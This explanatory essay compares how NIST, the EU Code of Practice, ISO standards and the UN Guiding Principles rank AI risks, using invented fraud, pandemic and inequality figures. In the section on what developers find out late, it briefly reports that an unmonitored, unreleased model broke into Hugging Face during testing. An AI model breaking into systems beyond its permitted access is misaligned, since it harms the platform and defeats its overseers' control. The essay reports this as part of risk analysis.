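# Ranking the risks of AI by likelihood and severity

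## What it means to rank the risks of AI

Ranking the risks of artificial intelligence means ordering the harms that AI causes, or might cause, by priority. Governments do this when they choose what to regulate, standards bodies when they write guidance, and AI companies when they decide what to test a model for before release. Most of them judge a harm by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The harms are hard to compare because they have very little in common.

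No organisation can work on every AI risk at once. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) start from a catalogue of 1,725 documented AI risks and find few systematic attempts to rank such risks. Some, such as deepfake fraud and privacy violations, already hurt people every day, while others look grave but relatively unlikely. Trying to eliminate every risk is not a solution either. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, warns that unrealistic expectations about risk lead organisations to waste scarce resources.

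After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments set up a recurring scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name prioritising the diverse risks of AI as a key challenge for policymakers. This is difficult partly because developers, cloud providers and the firms that deploy models share little information with one another, so outsiders struggle to tell which risks are most likely or most damaging. Researchers also lack evidence on how to measure the severity, spread and timing of the newer risks, so policymakers must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

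### The basic terms

In most writing on AI safety, a risk is a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. For the risk that an electric kettle scalds a child, the likelihood is the chance that this happens in a given household in a given year, and the severity is how bad the burn would be.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance each year, if it stays constant and each year is independent of the last, comes to about 9.6% over a decade. Two people who quote those two numbers may therefore agree completely. ISO's general guideline, *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, defines likelihood more loosely as any chance of something happening, whether it is measured or judged subjectively, and whether it is expressed in numbers or words. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management*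 (2022), which reproduces ISO's companion vocabulary, reserves "probability" for a number between 0 and 1. The difference matters little in practice, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use the two words interchangeably in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it occurred; some guidance calls it impact, magnitude or consequence. A scam that empties one household's savings is less severe than one that brings down a bank, even if the first kind happens a thousand times as often.

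*Expected harm* puts the two together. Take every possible outcome, multiply its probability by its severity, and add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Suppose a homeowner faces a 10% chance this year of a burst pipe that would cost $5,000, and a 0.2% chance of a fire that would cost $500,000. The pipe contributes $500 and the fire $1,000, so the expected harm for the year is $1,500. The fire is a *tail risk*, a risk that matters because of its improbable but extremely severe outcomes. It accounts for two thirds of the expected harm, although 998 of every 1,000 such homeowners will not have a fire that year.

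An *ongoing harm* is one that is already occurring, such as AI-enabled fraud. The useful questions are therefore how often it occurs and how much damage it does, and these can be hard to answer. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI in scams, blackmail and fraud as well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or damaging it is.

*Risk tolerance* is the level of risk that an organisation or a society is prepared to bear. Some industries express it as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. No comparably explicit limit is in general use for AI. Several developers publish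 frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tracks and what it will do at set thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues find that these frameworks typically contain no quantitative risk threshold. Companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through their actions.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The definition of risk as possible harm comes from safety engineering. ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. In this sense, a company that plans to release a model in March faces a risk that the release will slip and also a risk that the model will sell better than expected.

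ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), generally known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

The definition an organisation adopts affects which risks it will rank. Under ISO 31000, risks are judged against the organisation's own objectives, so an injury to a stranger counts to the extent that avoiding it is among those objectives. ISO softens this by telling organisations to consider their obligations and the views of the people their decisions affect, but the organisation still sets the objectives. Guide 51 starts from harm, whoever suffers it. However, a literal reader would leave out a loss of trust in elections or a widening gap between rich and poor, because neither is an injury to health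 or damage to property.

Ziosi and colleagues take the sequence of stages from ISO 31000 and the focus on harm from Guide 51. That seems the right combination for ranking AI risks, as long as "harm" includes more than physical harm. NIST includes harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

### Where the ranking happens

ISO wrote its guideline for any organisation and any type of risk, and other schemes follow broadly the same stages. (A third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, which will replace the 2018 text, had reached committee draft by mid-2026.) The stages are easiest to follow with an ordinary product, so we return to the kettle, this time from its manufacturer's side.

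The manufacturer first sets the scope by choosing which products, markets and years to cover. It also writes the risk criteria it will later use to judge whether a risk matters. ISO says these should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources. The organisation should also decide in advance how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, how it will handle time, and how it will determine the level of a risk. These choices settle much of the ranking before anyone examines a kettle. For example, if a firm counts only injuries within one year of purchase, slow poisoning from a bad lining will rank lower.

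Next the firm identifies risks, which means finding and describing them. ISO asks organisations to include risks whose sources lie outside their control, and to bear in mind the biases and assumptions of the people identifying them. The second request is sensible because a firm can't rank a risk it has overlooked.

In the third step, analysis, the firm estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and considers how well its existing controls work and how confident it is in its estimates. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and it advises using several techniques together. This difficulty matters little to a kettle maker with decades of accident records, but it applies to many of the AI risks that people worry about most.

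In the fourth stage of ISO's text, evaluation, the firm compares each risk with the criteria it wrote at the start, not with the other risks. It then decides whether to do nothing further, keep its existing controls, study the matter more, consider treatment or rethink its objectives. If scalds and electric shocks both exceed what the firm will tolerate, both get the same result, and the firm still does not know which to tackle first.

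An explicit order appears only in the last stage, treatment. The firm can drop the product, remove the source of the risk, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the cost through insurance, or knowingly accept the risk. ISO asks for a treatment plan that states the order in which the firm will carry out its measures. The firm also weighs cost and effort at this stage, so it can have good reasons not to treat the most dangerous risks first. The kettle maker may fix a minor shock hazard this month because the fix is a ten-cent washer, and leave a worse scalding hazard for next year's redesign.

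ISO's 2018 standard gives no formula for ranking risks and leaves the method to the organisation. Saeri and colleagues summarise it as advising organisations to prioritise by likelihood-weighted impact, or expected harm. This is a common method, but the standard does not prescribe it. NIST's rule that the highest risks in a given context deserve the most urgent attention also does not specify how to identify those risks.

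### A product with no single use

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, so nobody fixes their uses in advance. One model may summarise documents, write software and answer questions about virology. Chatbots built on large language models are the most familiar example, but image generators and AI agents that operate a computer also qualify. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data instead of programming each task by hand.

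This prevents the first steps of the ISO/IEC safety procedure from working. Those steps identify the likely users, the intended use, and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. Assessors use the answers to list the hazards, then base their estimates on that list. A kettle maker can complete the first steps in an afternoon, because the users are households, the intended use is boiling water, and a foreseeable misuse is a toddler pulling on the cord.

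The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model's skill at writing software also helps people write malware. Other companies adapt the model and build it into products that the developer may know little about, and Ziosi and colleagues find that this reuse blurs the distinction between a system's user and its producer. They add that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow AI, meaning AI built for one function.

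It is hard to estimate how likely a harm is without knowing how a model will be used, because it is unclear who will be exposed or how often. Severity also depends on the use. Saeri and colleagues note that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. An invented court citation, for example, is more serious in a legal brief than in a student's essay. A ranking that suits one deployment of a model may therefore be wrong for another.

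### Three risks from one model

Imagine a single general-purpose model that contributes to three risks. All the figures below are inventions, picked to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Risk | Likelihood | Damage if it occurs | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Near certain | $20 billion a year | About $20 billion a year |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% a year | $2 trillion | $20 billion a year |
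| Slow rise in inequality | No one can date it | No one can price it | No figure possible |

The fraud is an ongoing harm. Its probability is close to 1, so its expected harm is the damage it does, $20 billion a year. The pandemic is a tail risk, and its expected harm is 0.01 × $2 trillion, which is also $20 billion a year. The two risks therefore rank equally by expected harm alone.

The two risks have the same expected cost, but their possible outcomes differ widely. Over ten years, the fraud is almost certain to cost about $200 billion, while the pandemic has a 90% chance of costing nothing and a nearly 10% chance of costing $2 trillion or more. The tie also depends on the pandemic's estimated probability. An analyst would rank the pandemic well ahead of the fraud at 2% a year and well behind it at 0.5%.

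The sum in the invented case leaves out the rise in inequality. Bengio and colleagues class effects on the labour market among "systemic risks", meaning risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. (In the EU AI Act the same phrase refers to large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.) They report that economists disagree about the size of these effects. Some expect new jobs to make up for the ones that AI displaces, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. No single event marks the start of the rise in the invented case, so it can't be given a yearly probability. To put a price on it, somebody would have to decide how much a more equal society is worth. Ziosi and colleagues raise the possibility that economic losses, physical injuries, diffuse harms to society and violations of rights are incommensurable, meaning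 that there is no common scale on which to add them up.

The table's cell for inequality is empty because nobody could measure it. Reading the cell as a zero would wrongly put inequality at the bottom of the list. NIST cautions that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

Halving the fraud would save $10 billion a year in expected harm, and so would halving the chance of the pandemic. A government that could fund only one of these programmes could give priority to the one that is cheaper or more likely to work. It could also put people who are losing their savings this year ahead of people who will probably never fall ill, or decide that it must avoid the risk of a $2 trillion loss whatever the cost. It would still have to decide how much money, if any, to set aside for inequality.

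## What official guidance says to put first

Standards bodies and regulators seldom rank particular AI harms. They mostly publish rules for ranking them, and the rules differ in how much weight they give to likelihood. In the invented case, fraud and an engineered pandemic each have an expected harm of $20 billion a year, and nobody can put a figure on inequality. A developer that followed the US framework would rank these three risks differently from one that followed the EU's code of practice or the UN's human rights principles.

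### The rule in the US framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework is voluntary, but Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that insurers and courts may expect a developer to show that it made reasonable use of the framework when the stakes were high. The framework's passage on priorities is only a few paragraphs long, and its meaning depends heavily on its qualifiers.

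NIST asks organisations to direct policies and resources according to a system's "assessed risk level and potential impact". The risk level already combines probability with impact, so the phrase, read literally, counts impact twice. The wording may just be loose, but an organisation that wanted to give severe harms extra weight could cite it.

Under the main rule, the highest risks in a given context get the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management. The organisation decides which risks those are, separately for each context. A bank and a biology laboratory that use the same model can therefore both follow the rule and rank the risks in opposite orders.

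NIST also offers a rough way to prioritize systems before a full assessment. Systems trained on sensitive personal data, or whose outputs affect people directly or indirectly, may deserve a higher initial priority. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may start lower. A model trained on public protein sequences that feeds its output into other software could therefore start near the bottom, even if someone might misuse it to design a toxin. NIST partly guards against this by asking for regular reassessment, because systems that don't interact with people can still affect their safety.

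One sentence goes beyond ranking. Where an AI system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, NIST wants development and deployment to "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples of such cases:

- significant negative impacts are imminent
- severe harms are actually occurring
- catastrophic risks are present.

NIST joins these three conditions with "or", so any one of them is reason enough to stop, but it does not rank them. Ranking them would be hard because imminence is about timing, an occurring harm is about what has already happened, and a catastrophic risk is about size. A company with both a severe harm under way and a catastrophic risk has two reasons to stop but no instruction on which problem to work on first.

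The passage also doesn't define "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic", or specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a threshold of one in a billion would block nearly every capable model, while a threshold of 50% would make the rule apply far too late.

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation may accept). It argues that tolerance depends on the context and the use, and that laws, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities can influence it. Where no guidelines exist, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It concedes that there may be contexts where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, and where a risk management framework is therefore "not yet readily applicable". General-purpose models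 seem to be one such context.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule on stopping. If each organisation sets its own tolerance, it also decides what is unacceptable, so the rule stops only those that would have stopped anyway. It makes more sense to read the three examples as a minimum that no organisation's tolerance should override. But NIST does not say this explicitly, and a developer that considered a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic tolerable could still claim to be following the framework.

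### How the wording came about

As early as December 2021, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) listed evaluating long-term, improbable, systemic and high-impact effects as an example of a challenge peculiar to AI. For scenarios that could be catastrophic for society, NIST suggested emphasizing the management of *aggregate* risk from such effects, along with work to ensure that more powerful systems are aligned, meaning that they act as people intend.

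The word "aggregate" matters because rankings usually assess risks one at a time. Suppose a society faces a hundred independent hazards, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%, yet all hundred may end up at the bottom of a list that scores each one separately. The word "aggregate" does not appear in the final rule on priorities.

The concept paper also had organisations prioritise risks by "measured severity", although an earlier step included assessing likelihood. Taken literally, this wording would rank risks by severity alone and leave out any harm whose severity nobody had measured.

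In the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in March 2022, NIST wrote that where a system presented unacceptable risks, the question was whether anyone should design, develop or deploy it at all, not how to manage the risk better. In one respect this was tougher than the final version, which treats a stop as a pause until the organisation has the risks under control. The draft did not list conditions for stopping.

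Barrett and his co-authors, then all at UC Berkeley, assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted some themselves. They advise organisations to look for scenarios with high consequences for society, not just the most likely ones. Organisations should also not ignore a scenario because they can't yet measure its probability or size, especially if the harm could be severe. They can enter such a risk in their risk register, a running list of known risks, and leave the score blank. They should also ask whether their answers would change if they looked beyond the next year.

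Barrett and colleagues offer companies a selfish reason to do this, since large harms to society can also hurt the company through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. The argument is sound for medium-sized disasters but weakens for the most extreme ones, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much other people lose.

The three conditions for stopping appeared in the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (August 2022). The Berkeley proposals, first published in June, may have encouraged NIST to include them, but their influence on the wording is hard to establish. NIST put the conditions under the heading of risk tolerance. Chris McClean, who annotated the second draft for the consultancy Avanade, objected that prioritisation comes from measuring risks, not from risk tolerance.

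A month later, the Berkeley group urged NIST to keep the new sentences. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asserts that there is broad agreement on putting the highest risks first, and that these include the three conditions. Four of its five signatories had written the earlier proposals, so this is weak evidence of wider agreement. The group's appeal to precedent is stronger, because NIST's own cybersecurity guidance already led, through a chain of references, to an impact scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

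The initial draft asked organisations to plan responses to all the risks they had listed, but the second draft narrowed this to "the most significant risks". UC Berkeley objected that fixing several smaller risks can be worthwhile, and that an organisation should choose how to handle each risk it has identified instead of ignoring the lesser ones. The final text still asks for responses only to risks "deemed high priority", so a risk ranked low may get no response at all, rather than just a later one.

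NIST made several small changes to the stop rule before it published version 1.0.

| | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | "In some cases" where a system presents "the highest risk" | Where a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Role of the three conditions | They spell out what "highest risk" means | They are examples, after "such as" |
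| Imminent impacts | Any negative impacts | "Significant" negative impacts |
| Place in the text | Under risk tolerance | Under risk prioritisation |

The most important change is from "highest" to "unacceptable". Every list of risks has a highest one, even if all of them are trivial, so an organisation can't use "highest" to decide when to stop. The new wording is better because it requires a standard from outside the list, although it leaves the organisation to supply that standard.

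Berkeley researchers Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap for general-purpose AI in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, which lists nine minimum practices for developers. Among other things, developers should set risk-tolerance thresholds, use them when deciding whether to proceed, and track important risks even if they can't yet measure them. The guidance leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds. The researchers tested it on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 after their release, using only public information, so the ratings reflect what the companies disclosed as much as what they did.

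### Demonstrated risks and speculative ones

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The document, usually called the Generative AI Profile, separates risks that are likely to occur in a given context from those that are unlikely or "more speculative and therefore uncertain". The clearest examples of likely risks are those that researchers have already demonstrated in similar contexts. Organisations may wish to allocate resources by the severity and likelihood of the harm.

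The Profile covers only risks for which there was evidence at the time of writing, which excludes speculative risks from more advanced, future systems, though NIST left room to add risks in later updates. This is defensible for guidance that companies can act on at once, but it departs from the advice of Barrett and colleagues, who warned against dropping a risk because nobody can measure it yet. A risk that belongs only to future systems gets no rank in the Profile, rather than a low one, so a reader may not notice that it is missing.

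NIST describes twelve risks, among them privacy violations, harmful bias, false statements that a model presents confidently, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapons risk comes first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST considered the evidence for it weak. Research at the time had found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, and anyone making such a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment.

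That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and is long out of date as a description of what models can do. A ranking based on demonstrated risks can quickly become outdated. An organisation that put biological misuse near the bottom in 2024 was following the evidence, but it would have needed to redo the ranking with each new generation of models.

NIST gives less prominence to slow social effects. It mentions labour markets and access to opportunity as examples of harm beyond any single system, but neither inequality nor job loss is among the twelve risks. Fraud is not listed separately either, although phishing appears under information security.

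### The EU's definitions and its code of practice

The EU AI Act, like NIST, defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Its definition of systemic risk determines priorities for the most advanced models. A systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

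Even a certain and enormous harm can fall outside this definition. If a free, three-year-old model helps scammers as much as the newest one does, their fraud is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules regard this link to high-impact capabilities as the core of the definition. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules, they write that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to confine the duties to risks at the frontier of capability.

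The rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts prepared the Code, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. A company that does not sign the Code must still meet its duties under the Act in some other way.

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

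- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or correct a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large groups of people or important decision-makers believe or do.

A signatory identifies further risks in three steps. It first lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, using broad types set out in an appendix. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, summarises these types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The signatory must also consider past incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the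 EU's AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each listed risk, and finally decides which are systemic, so it has discretion over every risk except the four compulsory ones.

Signatories treat speculative risks differently from NIST's Profile. They recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and agree to consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. A risk can therefore be listed because of where the technology is heading, before anyone has demonstrated it.

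For each risk on the list, the signatory develops scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The European Commission text permits almost any format for these estimates. A company can give a probability distribution, a range of percentages next to a range of damage in euros, a grid entry such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable given how little anyone knows about some of these probabilities. But if a company describes one risk in euros and another in a word, nobody can say which is larger.

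The Code tests each risk against a limit, so it does not depend on that comparison. For each risk, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A tier might be the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company may use another criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four compulsory ones. It must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around.

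Likelihood matters less here than the definition of risk suggests. A company has to estimate probabilities and take its analysis into account, but it can base its tiers on capability alone. A model that could help build a weapon reaches the same tier whether one person would attempt it or a thousand would. This is practical because capability is easier to test than human intentions, but it means that two risks with very different probabilities can receive the same treatment.

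If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable, so a good result on cyberattacks can't make up for a bad one on biological weapons. The signatory must also find the *overall* systemic risk acceptable, so a model could pass every separate test and still fail. This requirement reflects NIST's early concern with aggregate risk, but the company again has to work out how to combine the risks.

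Under the principle of proportionality, larger risks should get more scrutiny, including deeper study and fuller documentation. This creates an order of priority, but the Code has no rule for dividing a limited budget between two unacceptable risks.

These rules appear to have changed little in 2026. In August, the copy on the Future of Life Institute's site still had the recitals and opening commitments of July 2025. Under the timetable lawmakers adopted with the Act, the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

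### International standards and the UN rule

ISO and IEC published two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general guideline on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. Auditors can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001. Under both standards, the organisation chooses its own risk criteria, so a certificate shows that a firm has a process for ranking risks but doesn't show which harms it puts first.

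The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with all its harms to human rights at once should begin with those that are most severe, or that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the victims can be restored to a position at least as good as the one they were in before. Likelihood is not part of the rule, and the UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the Principles gives it only a secondary role.

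Suppose the owner of a garment factory pays 1,000 workers a week late every month and has also blocked a fire exit. The late wages are certain and a deadly fire is unlikely, so a ranking by expected harm could put the wages first if a fire were unlikely enough. Under the UN rule, the owner clears the exit first, because nobody can undo a death. One argument for this rule is that the workers bear the danger while the owner would be estimating the odds, and an owner who wants to save money has a reason to estimate them low.

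One weakness of the rule is that it sets no minimum likelihood. Applied mechanically, it would put an almost impossible massacre ahead of a harm that ruins thousands of people this year. It also leaves open how to compare a grave harm to a few people with a moderate harm to many. It seems best suited to plausible harms, where the dispute is over how likely they are rather than whether they could happen.

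Barrett and colleagues base part of their AI guidance on these Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which puts slow economic harms on the list. Under the rights to decent work and an adequate standard of living, they have organisations ask how a system might displace workers, which can be answered without estimating when this would happen or how much it would cost.

### The rules applied to one model

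The table applies each rule to the three risks in the invented case.

| Rule | Fraud | Pandemic | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Tied for first | Tied for first | No place |
| NIST: highest risk in context | First for a bank | First for a firm that sells synthetic DNA | Depends on the organisation |
| NIST: when to stop | Reason to stop | Reason to stop, if a 1% chance counts as "present" | Probably not a reason to stop |
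| NIST: Generative AI Profile | Partly covered, as phishing | Covered, but with weak evidence in 2024 | Not among the twelve risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Assessed only if systemic | Always assessed | Assessed only if systemic |
| UN Guiding Principles | Second or third | First | Second or third |

Because all three harms come from one model, a developer that follows the stop rule and withdraws the model over the fraud also removes its contribution to the pandemic risk and to inequality. The order of the harms matters again only when the developer chooses what to fix before bringing the model back, and NIST's three conditions do not help it decide.

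Fraud is the difficult case under the EU Code. The developer could leave it out by showing that older models are just as useful to scammers. A regulator might answer that the newest model, unlike older ones, can run thousands of convincing conversations at once, or that deception on this scale is harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess. Inequality raises a similar problem. It clearly affects society as a whole, but it builds up from many models and many employers' decisions, so a developer could argue that its model isn't the cause.

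Under the UN rule, the pandemic comes first because it could kill very large numbers of people. Second place is less clear. Inequality could come ahead of fraud because a gap between rich and poor may become harder to close the longer it lasts, while fraud can be partly remedied when banks refund victims. This is the only rule in the table under which inequality clearly might rank above fraud. But someone who thought first of pensioners losing their savings would reasonably put fraud second.

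The rules' rankings would differ more if new evidence lowered the pandemic's estimated probability from 1% a year to 0.1%. Its expected harm would fall to $2 billion, a tenth of the fraud's, and an analyst who ranks by expected harm would move it well down the list. A company that follows the UN rule would still put it first. A signatory of the EU Code would still have to assess it, and if the model's capabilities had not changed, the risk might well remain in the same tier.

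## How risks get onto the list for a general-purpose model

A company can rank only the risks it has identified. If the developer in the invented case had never thought of fraud, the pandemic would come first by default, however carefully it estimated the pandemic's probability. Omissions are also harder to catch than bad estimates, because a reader can dispute a score but may not notice a missing row. So Ziosi and colleagues want a company's risk register to record how the company searched for risks and what it assumed, as well as the risks it found.

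Older industries have structured ways to search for risks. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply set guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each property of a system. For a kettle, "no water" leads them to consider an overheated element, and "more water" leads them to consider a spout that spits. With a fishbone diagram, they start from a bad outcome and work back through its possible causes.

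Ziosi and colleagues find that these methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models, because engineers developed them for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. It is unclear what the guide word "more" would apply to in a model that writes software and also answers questions about virology. Working backwards from a harm to its causes is more promising. Ziosi and colleagues cite Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who recommend fishbone diagrams when uncertainty is high, but not for risks that arise from complex interactions, such as a race between developers.

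Records of past incidents are less useful for identifying the risks of a general-purpose model than those of a kettle. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the events that attracted the most attention, which may not be the most common or the most harmful. For example, they are likely to include a faked video of a celebrity but miss a scam that a pensioner was too embarrassed to report. They also omit harms that have never happened.

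### What developers find out late

Developers do not fully know what their own models can do. In August 2026, after a few days of new tests on Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had them. With suitable tools and no step-by-step human guidance, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them.

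Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that underestimates a capability is also likely to leave the resulting risks off its list.

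Other harms arise only after a developer releases a model. Suppose a model slightly favours certain names when it summarises job applications. The bias does little damage in a single chat, but becomes large-scale discrimination if a recruitment firm uses the model to filter 100,000 applicants. Developers often assess a model before anyone has built the product that will cause the harm.

The information needed to spot such harms is spread along the supply chain. In the case of fraud, each party might see the following:

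- The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. It can see users' requests if it runs the model itself, but a scammer's request for a friendly message to a grandmother looks innocent.
- The company that builds a product on the model knows its customers and their complaints, but may know little about the model's training.
- The cloud host can see how much computing power a customer uses, but often not what for.
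- The victim's bank sees the money leave, but can't tell whether a model wrote the message that persuaded the victim to send it.

No single party could work out from its own records that the model contributes to $20 billion of fraud a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it may see nothing of how people use the model after release. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the components that an AI product depends on, or to settle who is responsible where those components meet. A proposed "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a product's parts, would help people trace a fault, but only after someone had noticed it.

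### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Companies can reduce the chance of missing a risk by starting from other people's lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository, from which Saeri and colleagues took their 1,725 risks, combines many of these lists in one database. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI risk repository*) searched for documents that classify AI risks across many settings. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later suggestions from experts brought the total to 74.

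The team classified the risks by cause and by domain. The first classification covers whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The second has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair treatment, hateful or violent content |
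| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Inequality, concentration of power |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Misaligned goals, unreliable systems |

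All three risks in the invented case have a place in this scheme. Inequality even has a subdomain of its own.

The figure of 1,725 counts entries in the source documents rather than separate dangers. A risk that many documents mention is therefore counted many times, and some entries are broad categories that include other entries. The same word can also refer to different things. One document uses "privacy" for a model that leaks its training data, and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance.

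The number of mentions doesn't measure a risk's importance either. Only 7% of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, perhaps because such systems are new. The team also excluded documents about a single type of risk, so specialist papers on deepfakes, for example, would not add to the count. They did not record how likely or severe any of the risks are.

The repository is most useful as a checklist. On average, the frameworks cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on a typical one would miss two thirds of them. The repository is a safer starting point, but it leaves out any risk that none of the 74 documents mentions, and Koessler and Schuett caution that any taxonomy can look more complete than it is.

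### How categories change a ranking

A risk's position also depends on how its category is defined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the $20 billion of fraud consists of $9 billion from investment scams, $6 billion from fake invoices and $5 billion from criminals who impersonate relatives. Suppose also that AI-assisted extortion costs another $4 billion a year. The table ranks these harms and the pandemic by expected harm per year, using three sets of categories.

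| Rank | Fraud as one category | Fraud split by type | Fraud merged with extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud and pandemic (tied), $20 billion each | Pandemic, $20 billion | Fraud and extortion, $24 billion |
| 2 | – | Investment scams, $9 billion | Pandemic, $20 billion |
| 3 | Extortion, $4 billion | Fake invoices, $6 billion | – |
| 4 | – | Impersonation, $5 billion | – |
| 5 | – | Extortion, $4 billion | – |

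The harms are the same in every column, but a government that funded only the top item would fund work on the pandemic under the second set of categories and work on fraud under the third. Anyone who wants money for a particular problem therefore has a reason to argue for a broad category that includes it.

Merging risks into one category also causes a problem when people estimate likelihood and severity separately. One of the repository's subdomains contains both cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm. When asked how likely this category is, a person may think of malware and answer "near certain", then think of a pandemic when asked about severity and answer "$2 trillion". Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of $2 trillion a year, a hundred times that of the pandemic in the invented case.

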